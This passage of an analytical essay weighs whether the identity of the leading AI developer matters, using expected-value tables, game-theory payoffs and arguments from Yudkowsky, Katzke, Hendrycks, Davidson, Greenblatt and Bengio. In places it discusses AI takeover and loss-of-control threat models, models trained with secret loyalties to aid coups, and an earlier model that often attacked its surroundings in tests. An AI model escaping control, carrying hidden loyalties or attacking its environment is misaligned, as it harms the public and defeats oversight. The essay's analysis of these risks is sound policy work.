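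Anthropic's lead was probably wider in the spring. Mowshowitz describes the step up to Mythos Preview as worth several ordinary releases, and American officials judged that OpenAI didn't reach similar abilities until GPT-5.6, released in the summer. But Anthropic didn't decide that it had met the threshold for automated research until after OpenAI had caught up. If AI research speeds up for every leading company at about the same time, this will keep happening, and a clause that applies only when a company has both a very advanced model and a large lead will rarely take effect.

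With OpenAI so close, Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals matters more, but the commitment requires strong evidence that those rivals are careful. OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards is some evidence, but it is self-reported and mostly concerns hacking. METR could supply better evidence if both companies gave it permanent access. It has investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI and studied Anthropic's research from the inside.

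## Arguments that the leader's identity should not decide the policy

OpenAI's founders, Anthropic's leaders and the American officials who restrict chip sales have disagreed about who should build advanced AI first, but all thought the answer mattered a great deal. Several writers think it matters much less. Some say that nobody could control the resulting AI. Others say that trying to be first leads to war or an accident, that the race is partly imaginary, or that no leader, however careful, should hold so much power.

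### If nobody can control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that developers grow modern AI rather than design it. Training rewards a model for behaving well, but nobody can determine its aims by inspecting its weights, and it may end up wanting something only loosely related to what the training rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners that contain no energy. A superintelligence with such aims would have reasons to take the resources people live on. Its makers couldn't learn by trial and error, because their method would have to work the first time on a system able to kill everyone.

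Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that stops everyone from building superintelligence. In their view, a careful company using present methods would fail as surely as a reckless one, and an American superintelligence would be no better for Americans than a Chinese one.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether they are right. Let the value of the outcome be the chance that AI stays under human control multiplied by the value of what the leader does with it, with loss of control counting as zero. Suppose a worse leader's use of AI is worth 0.5 and a better leader's 0.9 (both figures are invented).

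| Chance that AI stays under control | Value with the worse leader | Value with the better leader | Gain from the better leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

For someone who believes the chance of controlling superintelligence is 5 per cent, the choice of leader matters little. Raising that chance by another five points under the worse leader would do more good than switching to the better one. For someone who believes the chance is 80 per cent, perfect control would add only 0.10 under the worse leader, while switching to the better leader would add about three times as much. The two will also disagree about whether to build superintelligence at all. To be better than building it under the best leader, a world without superintelligence has to be worth more than 0.045 for the first person and more than 0.72 for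 the second.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point without numbers in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the safety problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone".

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that the chance of control varies by leader. If a careful leader could raise it from 5 to 20 per cent, the expected value would rise from 0.025 to 0.18, and better values alone would account for only 0.02 of the increase. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that care can improve the odds this much with present methods. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's Astra never attacked its surroundings in a test designed to tempt it, while an earlier model often did, so developers can correct a fault they have seen. Yudkowsky and Soares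 dispute that this helps with a fault that first appears in a much stronger system.

Someone who accepts the whole book might still care who is ahead. A leader that agreed with the book would stop and explain why, and a leading country would have more to offer in treaty negotiations. These are reasons to want a leader who will stop, but not to want a careful one to finish first.

### When the reasons for racing are reasons not to

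In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the beliefs of people who want America to race are true, racing is a terrible idea. They say a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to overcome another country's nuclear weapons, and if governments are rational and know this. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

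Rival governments have a strong reason to stop the leader before it builds advanced AI. Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which Beijing could reasonably take as a threat. China might see a limited attack on American data centres as less dangerous than letting America finish. Katzke and Futerman see three ways America could avoid this. Its rivals might not have noticed what was coming, but then America has no reason to race. It might keep the project secret, which is hard when the data centres are huge and use so much power. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which means the race is close and there is no time left for safety work.

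This argument challenges the view that tight security is simply a way to keep a lead. Security that stops rivals from keeping pace by stealing the weights may leave them with no option but to attack.

A country that escaped war would still have to control the AI. To give a decisive advantage, the AI would have to outmatch every other advanced AI as well as every army. That would probably require very fast improvement, which is when control is hardest. A third danger is domestic, because whoever ran the system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, soldiers and voters. If a country had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each danger (again an invented figure), it would have about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding all three.

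Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (These payoffs follow the reading of their table that fits their description.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect, and the worse a race would be, the more error they can tolerate. Roussel and colleagues find the same need for trust in the middle range of their model.

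The weak point is the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If it were 12, a country would prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, and racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did. A president who thinks the danger of losing control is small might well have that preference. The trust dilemma holds only if both governments fear losing control and each knows that the other does.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an example. Suppose America is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. It would hold back if it put the chance of losing control at 30 per cent, or if inspections lowered its estimate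 of the chance that China would build superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control usually fails because checking a rival closely enough to trust it also reveals its military secrets. On this account, arms control works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and a country doesn't yet depend on it. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That looks less likely now than it did in 2024. The companies nearest to superintelligence are approaching it by improving products that they sell to millions of people, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing than outsiders had assumed. Katzke and Futerman did warn that better algorithms could make such projects harder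 to spot.

The control calculation gives a rough idea of how much danger a race can add before a better leader stops being worth it. Suppose controlled AI is worth 0.5 under the worse leader and 0.9 under the better one. If nobody hurries, the worse leader gets there first with an 80 per cent chance of control, which gives an expected value of 0.40. If the better leader has to race to win, it needs a 44 per cent chance of control to match this. If the worse leader's chance is only 5 per cent, the better leader needs 2.8 per cent. In both cases, racing is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of control by less than four ninths. To decide whether to race for a better leader, you therefore need to know how much the race would reduce the chance of control, and people who agree about the risks of AI can disagree completely about the size of that reduction.

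### Rivals who would sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to interfere, but they hope this could keep the peace. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect others to spy on the project, then secretly damage its training runs and, if all else fails, attack the data centres. Since the great powers can all do this to one another, none can count on finishing such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear what they would attack and to build data centres away from cities.

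A good safety record would be little protection. A Chinese general would ask what an American AI could do to China, and it would hardly be reassuring that its makers had tested it thoroughly. But Hendrycks and colleagues aren't indifferent to who is ahead. They want America to make its own chips and stay competitive, as long as it doesn't try for a monopoly on superintelligence. (Wang joined Meta a few months later to lead its work on superintelligence.)

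A government considering a strike on a rival's AI project would find it hard to know when to act, because AI improves gradually inside companies and is harder to detect than a missile launch. METR needed Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate how fast the company was moving. A foreign government with worse information might strike too early, or wait until the AI had spread to too many computers to destroy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each go to war expecting to win.

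The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, rivals have less reason to sabotage each other, but they also lose the main military reason to race, which weakens the argument that America must win.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University distinguished three dangers. Describing AI as a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful public debate seem dispensable and rivals look like enemies. If a race does start, developers cut corners on safety, and whoever wins may have too much power. They wanted governments and researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead.

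When Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), many people in Washington took the race for granted. He argued that there was little evidence of an all-out Chinese effort to build superintelligence, and that China's government was more interested in using AI throughout its economy. Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing", but worry that America could change that. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, and in September 2026 Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from these statements that China should hurry too.

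The missile race of the late 1950s supports this argument, because the United States sped it up out of fear of a Soviet lead that didn't exist. Fear of losing a race also hinders domestic regulation, as Trump's reason for postponing his executive order in May 2026 shows.

However, a race can happen without Beijing's approval. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company is aiming for AGI, and the best Chinese open models have stayed within months of the American frontier, regardless of what the Chinese government wants. American companies would also be racing each other if China had no AI at all. Google rushed to release Bard because of ChatGPT, not because of rhetoric about China.

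A supporter of chip controls might add that intentions can change in a week, while a lead takes years to build. This is a fair reason to monitor China and keep some advantage, but not to tell the Chinese government that whoever finishes second will lose everything. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh seem right that governments can make a race worse by announcing one, though changing how governments talk about it wouldn't do much to slow OpenAI or Anthropic.

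### A careful leader could still seize power

The better leader is worth 0.9 in the calculation because it uses AI well. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give reasons to doubt that any leader deserves such a high figure. They argue that seizing a country has always required help from many people, such as soldiers and government officials, who can refuse. A leader with enough capable AI could do without them.

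"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangerous situations. An institution might replace its staff with AI that obeys only the person at the top. Somebody might train a model with a secret loyalty, which could persist when other organisations, including an army, adopt the model. Or a few people might have sole access to AI good enough at hacking, planning and making weapons to help them take over. In each case, the danger comes from AI obeying the people who direct it, and does not require AI to escape control.

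A leader can test its models carefully and still decide that it should hold on to power for everyone's good, so preventing accidents isn't much of a defence against a coup. Two of OpenAI's founders warned Musk in 2017 that the control he wanted over the company could make him a dictator. Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended strict secrecy and a single national project to protect America's lead, but these measures would also leave fewer people in a position to notice a coup or refuse to help.

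Suppose Davidson and colleagues are right, and a well-meaning leader without outside checks is worth only 0.6. With an 80 per cent chance of control, replacing the worse leader then adds 0.08 instead of 0.32. If checks could raise any leader's value to 0.8, they would add 0.24 without changing the leader. Davidson and colleagues suggest rules that forbid models from helping with coups, inspections for hidden loyalties, and sharing the most powerful systems among several parts of government.

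The leader's character still matters, because the leader has to accept the checks. A developer that lets outsiders inspect its models before it is dominant is a safer choice than one that promises to do so afterwards. But anyone can verify whether a developer has allowed inspections without judging whether its chief executive is a good person.

### The case for a careful leader

Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and then joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argues that a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in testing for danger, providing believable evidence of it, and supporting regulation that its rivals oppose. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that this probably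 outweighs the harm it does by intensifying the race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure of this than he would like, and he considers himself more worried about misalignment than the typical person there.

*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* similarly counts "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four kinds of helpful work, along with alignment research, information security, and standards and monitoring. It acknowledges that many of its readers assume these AI projects do more harm than good.

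Both arguments are mainly about controlling AI. On this view, a careful leader would make AI safer for everyone and might make other companies more careful. Amodei and Aschenbrenner rely more on the claim that democracies would use AI better than the Chinese Communist Party. A person can accept either claim without the other. If a careful leader's main contribution is to safety, it shouldn't take risks to stay ahead, but it might have to if its main contribution is to keep power away from a dictatorship.

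Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) believes the company and its leaders are sincere, and thinks their sincerity is part of the problem. People who are sure they are more careful than their rivals have an unselfish reason to compromise on safety to stay ahead. They also have a reason to think badly of those rivals, because a more charitable view would make their own speed harder to justify. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's hawkish attitude towards OpenAI and China has held back cooperation.

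This affects the calculation because the figures of 0.5 and 0.9 come from the people who want to be the better leader. If employees at OpenAI and Anthropic each gave their own company 0.9 and the other 0.5, both groups would think they had good reason to race, and at least one group would be wrong.

Zarkesh's letter is one person's impression, and somebody who has just left a company may judge it harshly. But Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, neither of which a company interested only in winning would do. Zarkesh is also somewhat cautious about OpenAI, praising it for publishing figures on how well its base models predict text, which could help companies agree on a pace, but noting that OpenAI may favour this measure because it would score well.

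### Different plans for different amounts of time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who works on controlling AI, sets out different strategies for different levels of political will, and therefore for different amounts of time for safety work. He adds a Plan E for when almost nobody makes an effort.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
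|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that otherwise has little interest | Hardly any, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None to speak of |

Greenblatt estimates a 7 per cent risk of an AI takeover under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. If avoiding a takeover counts as keeping control, these figures can be used in the earlier calculation. Having the better leader under Plan E adds 0.10, while moving from Plan E to Plan A adds 0.34 even with the worse leader. On his estimates, greater political will adds more than a better leader, though a better leader may help to create that will.

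Under Plan A, it makes little difference which developer is slightly ahead, because the same agreement binds every serious developer. Plan C depends almost entirely on what sort of company leads, since that company decides by itself whether to spend its few months of lead on safety. Anthropic's public lead of about four months in November 2026 would have been enough for a short version of Plan C, but it was gone in eight days.

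This approach makes more sense than deciding in advance that the leader is all-important or irrelevant. One practical drawback is that nobody announces which plan the world is on. A company can say it would prefer Plan A, then do the minimum and blame governments for not acting. Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, and therefore into the people who work at AI companies.

### Should careful people leave?

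On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, asked researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work to quit frontier AI companies, in a Transformer article titled *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026). He rejected the argument that America must reach advanced AI before China, and each company's argument that it must get there before the others. In his view, no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely. He admitted that there are real reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought that safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship.

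A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning. Bengio quotes his description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. Joseph Rotblat described the physicists who stayed at Los Alamos in much the same way.

Bengio's advice could make things worse if careful people need to be at the front. The people most likely to follow it work at Anthropic, which has the most employees who worry about safety. Carlsmith reports a common complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of them. If they all left, Anthropic would slow down or become less careful, while a company where nobody followed the advice would carry on as before. The lead could then pass to the developer least worried about safety.

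Bengio could answer that swapping the better leader for the worse one matters little if no company can control what it is building. In the calculation, the swap loses 0.02 when the chance of control is 5 per cent, and a public walkout that persuaded governments to act could easily be worth more than that. When the chance is 80 per cent, the swap loses 0.32, and the walkout looks reckless. So his appeal is of little use in deciding whether careful people belong at the front unless one has already decided how hard control is.

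It does test the narrower question of whether people inside are achieving enough to justify the work they do to speed things up. There is some evidence on both sides. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both paused parts of their training, which seems unlikely to have happened if nobody there cared about safety. But Anthropic's models were also improving twice as fast as a year earlier. People can also stay and speak out publicly, an option Rotblat's colleagues did not have. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key members of Anthropic's staff publicly endorsed Coxon's warning and kept their jobs.

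Bengio has a stake in his advice. He wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He says it answers to no shareholders and is running its own race. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit whose founders distrusted the leading companies, and within three years it found that it couldn't afford the computing power it needed. LawZero may avoid this problem if it never tries to match the most advanced models, but then it will have to persuade the companies that build them to use its methods.

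Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. METR's staff can examine the most advanced models and tell the public what they find, without making those models more capable. But there are far fewer such jobs than there are at the companies, and a company can withdraw the access that makes them useful.
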